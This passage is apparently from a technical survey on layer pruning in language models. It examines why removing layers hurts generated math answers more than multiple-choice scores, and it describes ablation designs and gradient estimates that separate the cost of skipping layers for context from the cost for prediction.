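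Scores can fall even when a model only has to rank the possible answers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 arithmetic prompts, such as "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:", by comparing only the probabilities of the ten digits at the next position. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduced accuracy. With a quarter of their layers removed, three models averaged 29% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

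Like a multiple-choice question, this test has few options and one scored position, and the model writes no text. The models still failed it, so the format alone can't explain why MMLU scores survive, and the failure on GSM8K can begin without a long answer.

### Errors in a long answer

A long answer gives a model more chances to fail. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it writes 200 tokens without a mistake only 13% of the time ($0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$). A per-token accuracy of 0.974 would be enough to explain Llama's collapse on GSM8K ($79.68 \times 0.974^{200} \approx 0.4$). On a benchmark that scores one token per question, the same model would lose less than 3% of its accuracy.

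The calculation is only a rough guide. It treats every unexpected token as fatal, although a different word may be just as good and a model can sometimes correct itself. It also treats errors as independent, although a wrong token stays in the text and every later token can attend to it. For the output of attention at the next step, He, Sun and colleagues split the error into three parts:

$$\Delta o_{t+1} \approx F(\Delta W, x_{t+1}) + F(\Delta x^{\text{prompt}}) + F(\Delta x^{\text{gen}}).$$

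$F$ stands for the effect of each source. The first source is the computation missing at the current token, the second is the altered keys and values in the prompt, and the third is the tokens the model has already generated. The first two are also present when the experimenter ranks single-letter answers. The third arises only when the model generates text, and its effect can grow from step to step.

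On a GSM8K-type problem, the outputs of the intact and the shortened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were similar at the first step and much less similar afterwards. This is weak evidence that mistakes accumulate, because two correct solutions with different wording would diverge too. In another test, He, Sun and colleagues always used the intact model's text and altered one layer at a time, so mistakes could not accumulate, but the probabilities still shifted substantially. A more direct test would feed the shortened model a correct solution token by token and count how often its most likely token is wrong.

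Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in two ways. When they ranked the answer choices by likelihood, removing the earliest layers caused most of the damage. When the models wrote their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially. The questions were the same, so the difference comes from the scoring procedure. Switching procedures changes several things at once, including the length of the answer, the feedback from earlier tokens and the need to produce a readable final answer, so the comparison doesn't show which matters most.

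HellaSwag partly separates two of these factors. Its answer options are several tokens long, but the experimenter supplies them, so the model's mistakes can't feed back into its input. If the number of scored positions mattered most, removing layers should lower HellaSwag scores more than MMLU scores. That happened in Llama-3.1-8B pruned with ShortGPT, which kept 94% of its margin over guessing on MMLU and 68% on HellaSwag. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the reverse, keeping 18% on MMLU and 45% on HellaSwag. The two benchmarks also test different things, so these results don't show which factor matters more.

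Long written answers can also keep their scores after a layer is removed, if the score doesn't depend on every token. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from three models, scores for summaries of news articles remained largely stable, except where a removal made the text itself break down. Removing particular layers sharply lowered scores on mathematics and code.

Shortened models also tend to repeat themselves. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing even a few layers can eliminate the benefit of longer reasoning, while performance on knowledge tasks remains stable. The shortened models got stuck in loops and reconsidered their reasoning less often. Loops would explain many failures, since a model that never reaches a final answer scores zero.

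Repetition doesn't explain every generation failure. Shrestha and colleagues measured how often the models repeated sequences of four tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B still wrote mostly fluent text after losing a layer in the region where removal did the most damage to mathematics and code. By contrast, Mistral-7B without layer 24 rambled on after a valid answer, but its score did not drop.

### Layers that mathematics depends on

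Particular layers may also matter much more for mathematics than for other tasks. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used four versions of each: the base model, one tuned on instructions, one trained on the outputs of a stronger model, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They removed one layer at a time from each version by setting the layer's weights to zero, then had the model write answers to 1,000 GSM8K problems, 500 harder problems from MATH500 and 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA.

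In Qwen, removing layer 23 (counting from 0) did the most damage to mathematics. In Llama, the critical layers were mostly 15 and 18. Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy on mathematics by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%, except when the first layers were removed, which left the models unable to write coherent text.

The critical layers were largely the same before and after post-training, and at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pre-training establishes these layers and later training leaves them in place. They tested only two model families of similar size, so other models may not have such layers, or may have them at different depths.

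In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen worked in orderly steps and correctly found a speed of 0.4 pages per minute, but then calculated 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama calculated 20/8 minutes as 4 minutes instead of 2.5.

The models also write their TriviaQA answers, so writing alone doesn't cause the large drops. But TriviaQA is a lenient comparison. Nepal and colleagues accepted any response that contained the right name, and a trivia answer can be short, whereas a mathematics solution fails if one intermediate number is wrong. Shrestha and colleagues removed that difference with their digit test and still found a loss of arithmetic. The two studies share several authors, so they are not fully independent.

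*When Less is More* (2026), an unreviewed personal blog post, provides a partly independent check. It found that removing layer 13, 15 or 18 from Llama-3.1-8B reduced GSM8K accuracy from 48% to 10% or 11%. These were the lowest scores outside the first two layers and the last one. Removing any single layer from 22 to 29 changed accuracy by between −7 and +11 points. Each test used only 100 problems, so even the 11-point gain could be chance.

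Removing deep layers together may explain Llama's fall to 0.38 with ShortGPT, since the losses from removing neighbouring layers don't simply add up. The removal of critical layers probably doesn't explain it. Su and colleagues found that block influence selects deep layers in this model, and the blog post suggests that the model can lose any one of these and still solve GSM8K problems.

Training can restore some of the lost ability. Shrestha and colleagues removed 8 layers from Llama-3.1-8B, which reduced its GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%. They then trained all the remaining weights on the intact model's solutions to the GSM8K training problems, which raised accuracy to 51.5%. Mistral-7B reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% when intact. A score near zero right after layers are removed therefore doesn't mean that the remaining layers can't do the task, but this training did not fully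 restore the original ability.

The same blog post compared the effect of removing each layer on GSM8K with the effect on perplexity. Across the 32 layers, the correlation was −0.083 in Llama-3.1-8B and +0.073 in Mistral-7B, both indistinguishable from zero. These results do not prove that perplexity and mathematics are unrelated, because the small number of problems adds noise that weakens any correlation. The two measures also agreed on the most harmful removals in Llama, where removing layer 0, 1 or 31 raised perplexity the most and left GSM8K at 0% to 2%. The weak correlations are consistent with the more careful finding by Su and colleagues that choosing layers by loss on Wikipedia text can ruin MMLU scores. Perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can hide a few failures at the digits that decide an answer.

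### Why changing the benchmark does not separate the two jobs

Multiple-choice and writing tasks both require the model to represent the context and predict the next token, so neither measures only one of them. Llama's scores with ShortGPT therefore don't show that the removed layers matter for prediction but not for context.

To rank the letters A to D, the model must represent the context, using the keys and values of the question's tokens. It must also predict the next token, using the state at the last prompt token to produce probabilities for the letters. If the same model writes its answer to the same prompt, its first step is the same computation. Ranking compares the probabilities of the four letters, while greedy decoding picks the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. Each layer has the same role in both cases at this step, because the layers finish before the probabilities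 are compared. Each later token the model writes again requires both representing the context and predicting the next token.

The same applies to tasks that seem to be entirely about context. Song and colleagues tested whether Llama-3.1-8B could find the value for a given key, scoring the answers by likelihood. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing later ones had almost no effect. The first layers might be needed to represent the list of keys and values, to turn the last token into a query that finds the right entry, or both. Removing a layer affected both the list and the last token, so the result is consistent with all three explanations.

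To tell these possibilities apart, one has to keep the benchmark fixed and vary the token positions at which layers are skipped. When He, Fu and colleagues skipped deep layers only for the prompt tokens before the last one, both likelihood scores and written answers stayed close to the intact model's.

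## Removing layers from the context or from the prediction

To measure the two jobs separately, an experimenter runs the same text through the same model four times, once for each combination of running or skipping the block at the earlier positions and at the predicting position. The prompt-only skipping by He, Fu and colleagues is one of these combinations, and it tests how much representing the context depends on the block. The other runs are needed to test how much the prediction depends on it and whether the two effects are additive.

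### Four runs and three costs

Let $c=1$ if the earlier positions skip the block and $c=0$ if they run it. Define $p$ the same way for the predicting position, and let $J_{cp}$ be the average loss on the scored tokens. The table shows the four runs for the prompt "The capital of Germany is", with made-up probabilities.

| Run | Earlier positions | Predicting position ("is") | Probability of "Berlin" |
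|---|---|---|---|
| $J_{00}$ | run every layer | runs every layer | 0.50 |
| $J_{10}$ | skip the block | runs every layer | 0.40 |
| $J_{01}$ | run every layer | skips the block | 0.20 |
| $J_{11}$ | skip the block | skips the block | 0.10 |

Three differences summarise the results:

$$\Delta_{\text{context}} = J_{10}-J_{00}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{prediction}} = J_{01}-J_{00},$$

$$\Delta_{\text{interaction}} = J_{11}-J_{10}-J_{01}+J_{00}.$$

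In the example, removing layers from the context lowers the log probability by $\ln(0.50/0.40) = 0.22$ nats, and removing them from the prediction lowers it by $\ln(0.50/0.20) = 0.92$ nats. If the two reductions added up, the probability with both removals would be $0.50 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. The actual probability is 0.10, so the interaction is $\ln(0.16/0.10) = 0.47$ nats.

In the $J_{11}$ run, every position skips the block. This is the whole-model ablation, and deleting the layers from the model gives the same loss. Its added loss is the sum of the three differences:

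$$J_{11}-J_{00} = \Delta_{\text{context}}+\Delta_{\text{prediction}}+\Delta_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The sum here is 1.61 nats, and a whole-model ablation gives only this total.

Only $J_{10}$ depends on the fill, the keys and values that stand in for the missing ones. In that run, the predicting position runs the block and attends to earlier positions that skipped it. In $J_{01}$ and $J_{11}$, the predicting position skips the block, so it needs no keys or values there. The difference $J_{11}-J_{01}$, which equals the context cost plus the interaction, is therefore the same for every fill. It measures the effect of skipping the block in the context when the predicting position also skips it.

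The same formulas work for accuracy with the signs reversed, but the interaction means little once a score reaches the bottom of its scale, a problem that loss avoids because it has no upper limit. Suppose a model scores 80% intact, 77% without the block on the context side, 0% without it on the prediction side, and 0% without it on either side. Removing the block lowers accuracy by 3 points on the context side and by 80 on the prediction side. Removing it from both can't lower accuracy by more than 80, so the interaction has to be −3.

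An interaction can be negative in loss too. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) describes models that apply the same few layers repeatedly and can use a different number of repetitions for prefill and for decode. One small model was trained with 25 repetitions on average. With only 2 repetitions in decode, its log-perplexity was 3.13 after a prefill of 5 or more repetitions and 2.89 after a prefill of just 1, an improvement of 0.24 from the shallower prefill. Unless a shallow prefill also helps when decoding is deep, the interaction is -0.24 or lower. This may be because a shallow predicting state fits better with keys and values of similar depth. But these models train at varying depths, so the size of the effect may not carry over to an ordinary model with a block removed.

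Two studies of faster inference cover different parts of the grid. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), a narrower version of a model does the prefill and the full version decodes. When the narrower version did both, the average benchmark score dropped to 72.8, with the largest losses on some reasoning and coding tests. Comparing $J_{11}$ with $J_{10}$ in this way gives the prediction effect plus the interaction, but not either one alone. In *SlimWise* (2026), which covers $J_{01}$, a decoder that has lost some of its experts (parallel MLPs, of which each token uses only a few) reads a cache written by the full model. Neither study removes layers, and the two Nemotron versions were trained together so that their caches would match.

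### A boundary between prompt and continuation

The easiest way to run this experiment is to split a stored text into a prompt of $N$ tokens and a continuation, and to score the model only on the continuation. A context-side ablation keeps the block active only from position $N$ onward, since position $N$ predicts the first continuation token. A prediction-side ablation keeps the block active only before position $N$.

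One parallel pass can do all this if each position has its own rule for which layers to skip. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (2026) uses such a pass for fine-tuning, stopping prompt tokens at a chosen layer and running answer tokens through the whole model. Fine-tuning adapts the model to the missing upper-layer keys and values, so the final loss doesn't measure how much the original model depended on them.

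Every run should also use the same continuation. If each version of the model writes its own continuation, the runs soon condition on different texts, and their losses are no longer comparable. Johnston and Smith had the intact model write 512 tokens after each of 20 documents. They fed those tokens one at a time to each altered version and compared its predictions with the intact model's at every step.

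Csordás and colleagues split a text at a random position $t_s$ instead of a natural boundary. They skipped one layer at all positions up to and including $t_s$, then measured how much the output probabilities and each later layer's additions changed at the positions after it. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to models of protein sequences. Some of these models don't work from left to right, so for those they hid 15% of the tokens, skipped the layer at a random subset of positions, and measured the effect at hidden tokens outside that subset. The method therefore works without a prompt or a left-to-right order, as long as the layer isn't skipped at the positions being scored.

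A boundary gives exactly the four runs defined above only for the first continuation token, because each continuation token is also context for later ones. With a 100-token prompt, the model predicts the 100th continuation token from position 199, which has 99 earlier positions before the boundary and 99 after it. In the context-side run, half of the context still runs the block, so the measured effect of removing the block from the context will usually be too small.

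The prediction-side run has the opposite problem, because skipping the block throughout decode also changes what the continuation tokens write to the cache. By the 100th token, half of the context comes from positions that skipped the block, so the measured effect includes damage to both the context and the prediction. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes a practical consequence in a system where some generated tokens leave the model early. If the system later has to rebuild the cache, it processes those tokens at full depth, and their keys and values may differ from the ones the model wrote while generating.

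An experimenter can reduce both errors by scoring only the first few tokens after the boundary, then moving the boundary through the text to score more. Scoring one token per boundary removes both errors, but each scored token needs its own pass.

### Two streams at every position

A stricter version gets the same result for all positions at once. It keeps two states at each position: a writing state $u_i^l$, which supplies keys and values to later positions, and a predicting state $r_i^l$, which produces the next-token prediction. Both start as the token's embedding and use the same trained weights. Let $F^l(x;\,A)$ be everything layer $l$ adds to a state $x$ when it attends to keys and values computed from the states in the list $A$. Let $b_l$ be 1 for layers in the block and 0 for the others. Then

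$$u_i^l = u_i^{l-1} + (1-c\,b_l)\,F^l\big(u_i^{l-1};\; u_1^{l-1},\dots,u_{i-1}^{l-1},\,u_i^{l-1}\big),$$

$$r_i^l = r_i^{l-1} + (1-p\,b_l)\,F^l\big(r_i^{l-1};\; u_1^{l-1},\dots,u_{i-1}^{l-1},\,r_i^{l-1}\big).$$

The output matrix takes only $r_i^L$ as input. This construction follows from the layer equations, and all experiments in this section use the simpler version with a boundary. Monea et al. and Langford et al. trained models with separate streams, whereas here the streams are only used to measure an ordinary model.

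The two lines differ in the last entry of the list, the key and value that a position supplies to itself. The predicting state has to supply its own key and value. In the four-layer example, suppose the block is layers 2 and 3 and only the predicting state skips it. At "is", the predicting state goes straight from layer 1 to layer 4, where it attends to "The", "capital", "of" and "Germany", which have all gone through layers 2 and 3. If it also attended to the writing state at "is", layer 4 would bring in what layers 2 and 3 had computed at that position. The block would then still contribute to the prediction, and we would probably underestimate how much skipping it harms the prediction.

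When the writing states skip the block, each stays the same from layer $s-1$ to the end of the block. The equations then use the identity fill, because every skipped layer computes its keys and values from the state that entered the block. To use a different fill, the experimenter replaces the block's writing states in the second equation.

In code, one can put two copies of the text into a single sequence of $2T$ tokens and give both copies of a token the same position number. The writing copy of token $i$ attends to the writing copies of tokens 1 to $i$, and the predicting copy of token $i$ attends to the writing copies of tokens 1 to $i-1$ and to itself. No other copy attends to a predicting copy, so it can't affect another token's prediction. Below the block the two copies are identical, so the second copy can start at layer $s$. Only $J_{10}$ and $J_{01}$ need two streams, because when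 $c=p$ the streams are identical in every layer and an ordinary pass is enough.

An attention mask isn't enough for layers that keep a running state of the text, as most layers of Qwen3.8-27B do. There, each predicting copy has to start from the state that the writing copies have built up to position $i-1$ and then add its own update.

Four equalities, which should hold up to rounding, can reveal errors in the code:

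- With $c=p=0$, the loss equals the intact model's.
- With $c=p=1$, it equals the loss after deleting the layers.
- At the first position of a text there is no earlier context, so $J_{10}=J_{00}$ and $J_{11}=J_{01}$.
- If the block is only the top layer and the fill is the identity fill, the context cost is zero at every position.

### The last prompt token

The two-stream version has no boundary, so no token needs special treatment. In the version with a boundary, the experimenter has to choose a side for the last prompt token. The usual definition of prefill, which *PrefillShare* (2026) also follows, includes that token, so skipping the block "during prefill" also skips it for the first prediction.

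He and colleagues skipped the last third of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers for the whole prompt, and compared this with skipping them for every prompt token except the last. The generated tokens ran through every layer in both cases.

| Positions that skip the last third of the layers | GSM8K | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.50 | 65.49 |
| all prompt tokens except the last | 80.21 | 63.13 |
| all prompt tokens | 77.33 | 11.45 |

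On HotpotQA, skipping the layers at all but one of the prompt tokens lowered the score by 2.4 points, and skipping them at that token too lowered it by another 51.7. Anyone who saw only the first and third rows could easily conclude that the deep layers are essential for representing a long context.

In the third row, every position involved in predicting the first output token skips the last third of the layers. The first token is therefore the same as in a whole-model ablation, and only the later tokens come from a context-side ablation. The skipped layers include the top one, so the output matrix is applied to a state it normally never receives.

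The score on GSM8K fell much less, by 2.9 points. He and colleagues warn that a bad first token leads to more errors later, but the two benchmarks probably differ in how much depends on that token. An answer in HotpotQA is often only a name or a "yes", so one wrong token can make it wrong. A solution to a mathematics problem can begin in many ways, and the full model writes everything after the first token. Measuring the loss on the first token separately from the loss on later tokens would test this explanation.

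In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) also found that the last token has a special role. When they removed or kept the hidden states of individual tokens at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the last token mattered most on social science questions from MMLU, especially in later layers. The answer to an MMLU question starts at that token, so this result mainly reflects its role in prediction rather than its value as context.

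Several methods for faster prefill run the last prompt token through every layer. *DepthGraft* (2026) sends only that token through the deep layers to produce the first token of the response. Johnston and Smith keep all layers for a longer stretch, usually the last 4,096 prompt tokens. This helps preserve quality, but only the tokens before that stretch skip layers, so a small drop in quality doesn't show that nearby tokens can skip them too. Csordás and colleagues instead skip the layer at the boundary position but leave the prediction made there out of the measurement, so it doesn't distort the result.

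### A claim that prefill is more sensitive

The boundary token may also help explain why *PDTrim* came to the opposite conclusion from He and colleagues. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed different sets of layers for prefill and decode, and they state that prefill is more sensitive to removal. They argue that removing layers during prefill alters the keys and values of all the prompt's tokens, which every decode step then reads, while removing layers during a single decode step alters the keys and values of only one token.

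This argument is based only on the number of altered positions, though some alterations matter more than others. Altering what the top layer adds at earlier prompt tokens, for example, never changes the output. Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error in the attention output, but this bound doesn't show how much the loss rises or which stage is harmed more.

Their experiment doesn't compare the two sides directly either. They first chose a set of layers to remove in both stages. Then they put each layer back for prefill only, and kept it there if accuracy on a small calibration set improved by more than 3%. They never tested removing a layer in prefill but keeping it in decode, because the decoder would then lack that layer's keys and values from the prompt. Of the four runs, they compared $J_{11}$ with $J_{01}$ and did not measure $J_{10}$. The difference between $J_{11}$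 and $J_{01}$ is the effect of removing layers only in prefill plus the interaction, so it doesn't show whether removing them only in decode has a larger effect.

With about a quarter of its parameters removed, Llama-2-13B averaged 47.3 over eight benchmarks when prefill and decoding lost the same layers, and 49.5 when prefill kept some of them. The intact model averaged 55.3. Keeping layers in prefill removes less computation, so a higher score is expected. Some of the removals also merged two neighbouring layers into one and trained the result, so these scores don't reflect ablation alone.

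All eight benchmarks use questions with a fixed set of answers, and Zhang and colleagues describe no separate treatment of the last prompt token. If their prefill includes that token, as it usually does, removing layers only during decode can't affect a one-letter answer. Putting a layer back for prefill would then restore the prediction of the answer along with the context, making prefill look more sensitive. This is only a possible explanation, since it depends on how they divided the scored text between the two stages. But it makes their result weak evidence that removing layers from the context does more harm than He and colleagues found.

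### Estimating the costs from gradients

Running all the combinations directly takes three altered passes for every block, plus one intact pass. He and colleagues used a cheaper estimate that gives a score for every layer from one forward and one backward pass per text. They multiplied both additions of each layer by a number $g_l$, which they call a virtual gate:

$$\hat h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + g_l\,a_i^l, \qquad h_i^l = \hat h_i^l + g_l\,m_i^l.$$

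The layer works normally at $g_l=1$ and is skipped at $g_l=0$. To treat the two stages separately, each layer has one gate, $g_l^{\text{prefill}}$, for the prompt tokens before the last one, and another, $g_l^{\text{decode}}$, for the last prompt token and all later positions. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum over all response tokens.

Consider one gate $g$ and leave all the others at 1. A second-order Taylor expansion around $g=1$ estimates the loss after the gate closes from the slope and curvature of the loss while it is still open:

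$$\mathcal{L}(0)-\mathcal{L}(1) \;\approx\; -\mathcal{L}'(1)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}''(1).$$

The slope is easy to compute, but the curvature is expensive. He and colleagues avoided computing it by sampling the responses from the intact model instead of using responses from a dataset. Write $P_g(y)$ for the probability that the model with gate $g$ gives to a whole response $y$, so that $\mathcal{L}(g)=-\ln P_g(y)$. The average slope over responses sampled from the intact model is

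$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}'(1)\big] = -\sum_y P_1(y)\,\frac{P_1'(y)}{P_1(y)} = -\sum_y P_1'(y) = 0.$$

The sum is zero because the probabilities of all responses always add up to 1, so changing the gate can only move probability from some responses to others. No change to the gate can make the model better at predicting its own samples. With human-written responses, the average slope need not be zero, since a slightly stronger or weaker layer might predict them better. The argument also requires responses to occur as often as the model's probabilities imply, so it doesn't hold for greedy decoding.

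The curvature of the loss for a single response is

$$\mathcal{L}''(1) = \left(\frac{P_1'(y)}{P_1(y)}\right)^{2} - \frac{P_1''(y)}{P_1(y)}.$$

The second term averages to zero for the same reason as the slope. The first term is the square of the slope. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(0)-\mathcal{L}(1)\big] \;\approx\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}'(1)^2\big].$$

He and colleagues drop the factor ½ and score each layer in each stage by the average squared gradient:

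$$\tilde I_l^{\text{prefill}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial g_l^{\text{prefill}}}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad \tilde I_l^{\text{decode}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial g_l^{\text{decode}}}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Leaving out the ½ doesn't change the ranking, but it doubles the estimated loss. It is more important to square the gradient for each response before averaging, because the average gradient is close to zero for every layer, even the important ones. He and colleagues calibrated on 200 examples and, based on the scores, skipped the last third of the layers during prefill.

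The estimate extrapolates from very small changes in the gate to closing it completely, so it works well for layers with small effects but can rank the important ones in the wrong order. For example, a model might choose between two tokens with log-odds of $4g$ for the first, so that the choice depends entirely on one layer. With the gate open, the first token has a probability of 0.98. Closing the gate lowers this to 0.50 and adds 0.60 nats to the loss on average over the model's own samples, but the estimate is only 0.14. If the layer instead contributes just 0.4 to the same log-odds of 4, the estimate is 0.0014 nats and the true value is 0.0016. The estimate can also be too high. If the intact model is evenly split between the tokens and closing the gate lowers the log-odds by 4, the estimate is 2.0 nats and the true value is 1.3.

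Scores for single layers also miss the interactions that Su and colleagues found between neighbouring layers, and the last third of a model consists entirely of neighbours. The same expansion gives an estimate for a whole block $B$ without any further passes:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{l\in B}\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial g_l}\Big)^{2}\right].$$

Expanding the square gives the single-layer scores plus a product for every pair of layers. Similarly, multiplying the summed prefill gradients by the summed decode gradients and averaging over responses estimates the interaction between the two stages. These estimates assume small changes to the gates, and removing a block is a larger change than removing a single layer. Experimenters should therefore run the actual ablation before making a claim about a particular block. He et al. did this for the context side, testing the model's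 accuracy with the last third of the layers skipped.

The prefill gate affects only the context, since none of its positions predicts a scored token. The decode gate affects both the context and the prediction, as does skipping the block throughout decode. To isolate the effect on prediction, one can block the gradient wherever a response token's keys and values feed into later positions, while keeping the path through the token's own key and value. This gives the gradient of the prediction-side loss in the two-stream version.

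Prompt and response lengths also affect comparisons between the stages. The prefill gate covers the prompt and the decode gate covers the response, while the loss is always computed on the response. With a short prompt and a long response, the decode gate acts at many more positions, and late response tokens can attend to plenty of text besides the prompt. A decode score several times as high as the prefill score may therefore partly reflect the dataset. Comparing layers within the same stage is safer because they all act on the same positions.

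## What later tokens read where layers were skipped

To get $J_{10}$, the experimenter runs the block for the predicting token but skips it for the earlier tokens. The earlier tokens then have no keys and values in that block, so the experimenter has to choose substitutes, and the measured loss depends on that choice.

Suppose every token before "is" skips layers 2 and 3 of the four-layer model. The layer-2 key and value of "Germany" depend only on $h_4^1$, the state after layer 1, which is intact, so the experimenter can compute them exactly. The layer-3 key and value have to be invented, because they depend on $h_4^2$, the state after layer 2, which the model never computed. Keys and values therefore have to be invented for every layer in a skipped block except the first. If the block has eight layers, that means seven of them, and if it has only one, nothing has to be invented.

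Models that stop processing a token early also lack that token's keys and values in the layers they skip. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, lists two usual remedies. The first is to apply each upper layer's own key and value matrices to the last state the model computed. This takes under 5% of the computation of a layer's attention and MLP, according to He et al. The second is to compute the missing entries properly when a later token needs them, but this is no use in an ablation because it runs the skipped layers.

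### The choice of fill

For most fills, the experimenter chooses a stand-in state $\tilde h_j^{\,l-1}$ for each earlier position $j$ and each skipped layer $l$, then applies the layer's own weights:

$$k_j^l = W_K^l\,\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde h_j^{\,l-1}), \qquad v_j^l = W_V^l\,\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde h_j^{\,l-1}).$$

The block starts at layer $s$, so $h_j^{s-1}$ is the last intact state.

| Fill | Stand-in state for skipped layer $l$ | Question it answers |
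|---|---|---|
| None | no key or value at position $j$ | Do later tokens need to attend to the context in these layers at all? |
| Identity | $h_j^{s-1}$ | Is the state that entered the block good enough for later tokens? |
| Frozen state | $h_j^{s-1}$, in the block and in every layer above it | Can all processing of the context stop at layer $s-1$? |
| Noise | $\lVert h_j^{s-1}\rVert\,\epsilon/\lVert\epsilon\rVert$, with a random vector $\epsilon$ | Does the content of the context still matter in these layers? |
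| Mean | the average of $h^{l-1}$ over other texts | Does it matter when the keys and values have typical sizes and directions? |
| Resampled | $h^{l-1}$ at a token of another prompt | Does the prediction follow this prompt or the other one? |
| Linear map | $A_l h_j^{s-1}+b_l$ | Can a linear formula replace the missing layers' effect on the context? |

The identity fill and the frozen state give the same keys and values inside the block and differ only above it. With the identity fill, the layers above the block run as usual at the earlier tokens, starting from $h_j^{s-1}$, while with a frozen state they don't run at those tokens. If the block includes the top layer, the two methods are equivalent.

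A model can also copy keys and values instead of states. *Position-Aware Depth Decay Decoding ($D^3$)* (2025) contrasts two early-exit methods: CALM copies the state and recomputes the keys and values from it, while SkipDecode copies the keys and values as well. It warns that errors may spread with either method. Copied keys have another problem in an ordinary model. Each layer has its own query and key matrices, which are trained to work together, so a key copied from layer 5 may not fit layer 8's queries.

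Noise usually has the same length as the state it replaces. Matching the length makes almost no difference to the keys and values, since Norm rescales the state first. But if later layers process the noise, a mismatch would make their additions too small or too large relative to it.

With the mean fill, what the predicting token gets from the context is easy to calculate. If the same average state stands in at every earlier position, all those positions have the same value $\bar v^l$. The attention weights add up to 1, so

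$$a_i^l = W_O\big((1-\alpha_{ii})\,\bar v^l + \alpha_{ii}\,v_i^l\big).$$

Apart from the token's own value, the layer adds the same vector for every prompt, and only its scale varies. Resampled states also remove the prompt's content but keep the natural differences between tokens.

### Frozen states, noise and swapped words

In 2024, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested several of these fills on four models that are now old: Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B, Yi-6B and Llemma-7B, which is tuned for mathematics. At each generation step, they altered the states of all earlier tokens from some layer $k$ upwards and left the current token alone. They therefore altered each generated token's states too, once the model moved on to the next token. This avoids the problem with a fixed boundary, where the block still processes part of the context.

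Llama2, Mistral and Yi, which have 32 layers each, did three of the four tasks:

- 194 questions of the form "What is the capital of Italy?", after one solved example
- 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of a given paragraph
- summaries of 100 news articles

Llemma added and subtracted single-digit numbers. With all its layers intact, it solved about 80% of the 110 problems with two terms and about 50% of the 1,210 problems with three.

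Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the context by keeping every earlier token at its state after layer $k$. This gives the same keys and values as the identity fill with a block from layer $k+1$ to the top. To make noise, they either shuffled the numbers within each state or drew a random vector of the same length. They inserted it only once, after layer $k$, and the layers above processed it like a normal state.

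| Task | Freezing the earlier tokens | Noise at the earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | harmless over about the top half of the layers | harmless over about the top 30% |
| Arithmetic | harmless over about the top half | harmless over about the top 10% |
| SQuAD | harmless from about layer 20 in Llama2, 25 in Yi and 30 in Mistral | harmless from layers 25 to 27 in Llama2; Yi and Mistral never fully recovered |
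| Summaries | harmless from about layer 20 in Llama2 and near the top in Yi; Mistral did slightly worse | harmless near the top in Yi; clearly worse in Llama2 and Mistral |

In almost every case on the capitals task, the effect of altering the context changed abruptly at a critical layer. Altering the context at that layer or lower left accuracy near the level of guessing, while altering it higher up did much less damage. The critical layer ranged from layer 8 (Llama2 with freezing) to layer 25 (Yi with shuffled states).

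From about halfway up the model to about 70% of the way up, noise damages the answers on capitals but freezing doesn't. Later tokens still need something from the context in these layers, but the states from halfway up can supply it, so this task doesn't require running further layers on the context.

If noise does no harm, that is good evidence that the content of the context no longer matters. Damage from noise is harder to interpret, because a random key can attract attention that should have gone elsewhere, and a random value pushes the predicting token's state in a random direction. Either effect could make the answer worse even in a layer where the model needs nothing from the context.

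Swapping words avoids most of this problem, because the replacements are real states from the right layer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz replaced the state of "Italy" with the state of "France" from the same layer in another prompt. The models answered "Paris" when the swap was in the lower two thirds of the layers, and "Rome" when it was in the top third. This suggests that later tokens had already read the country's name by the top third. It doesn't show that the predicting token had, since other tokens in the question could have read the name and passed it on later.

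Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also skipped attention from a chosen layer upwards and ran only the MLPs. On capitals, SQuAD and summaries, this had a similar effect to shuffling the states. On arithmetic, accuracy fell to chance in every case, and they suggest that the model needs attention through the top layer when every token matters. But adding noise at the earlier tokens in the top 10% of layers did not lower accuracy on the same problems. Skipping attention also removes what a token adds to itself through its own value, which the noise leaves in place, so the drop on arithmetic may have little to do with the context.

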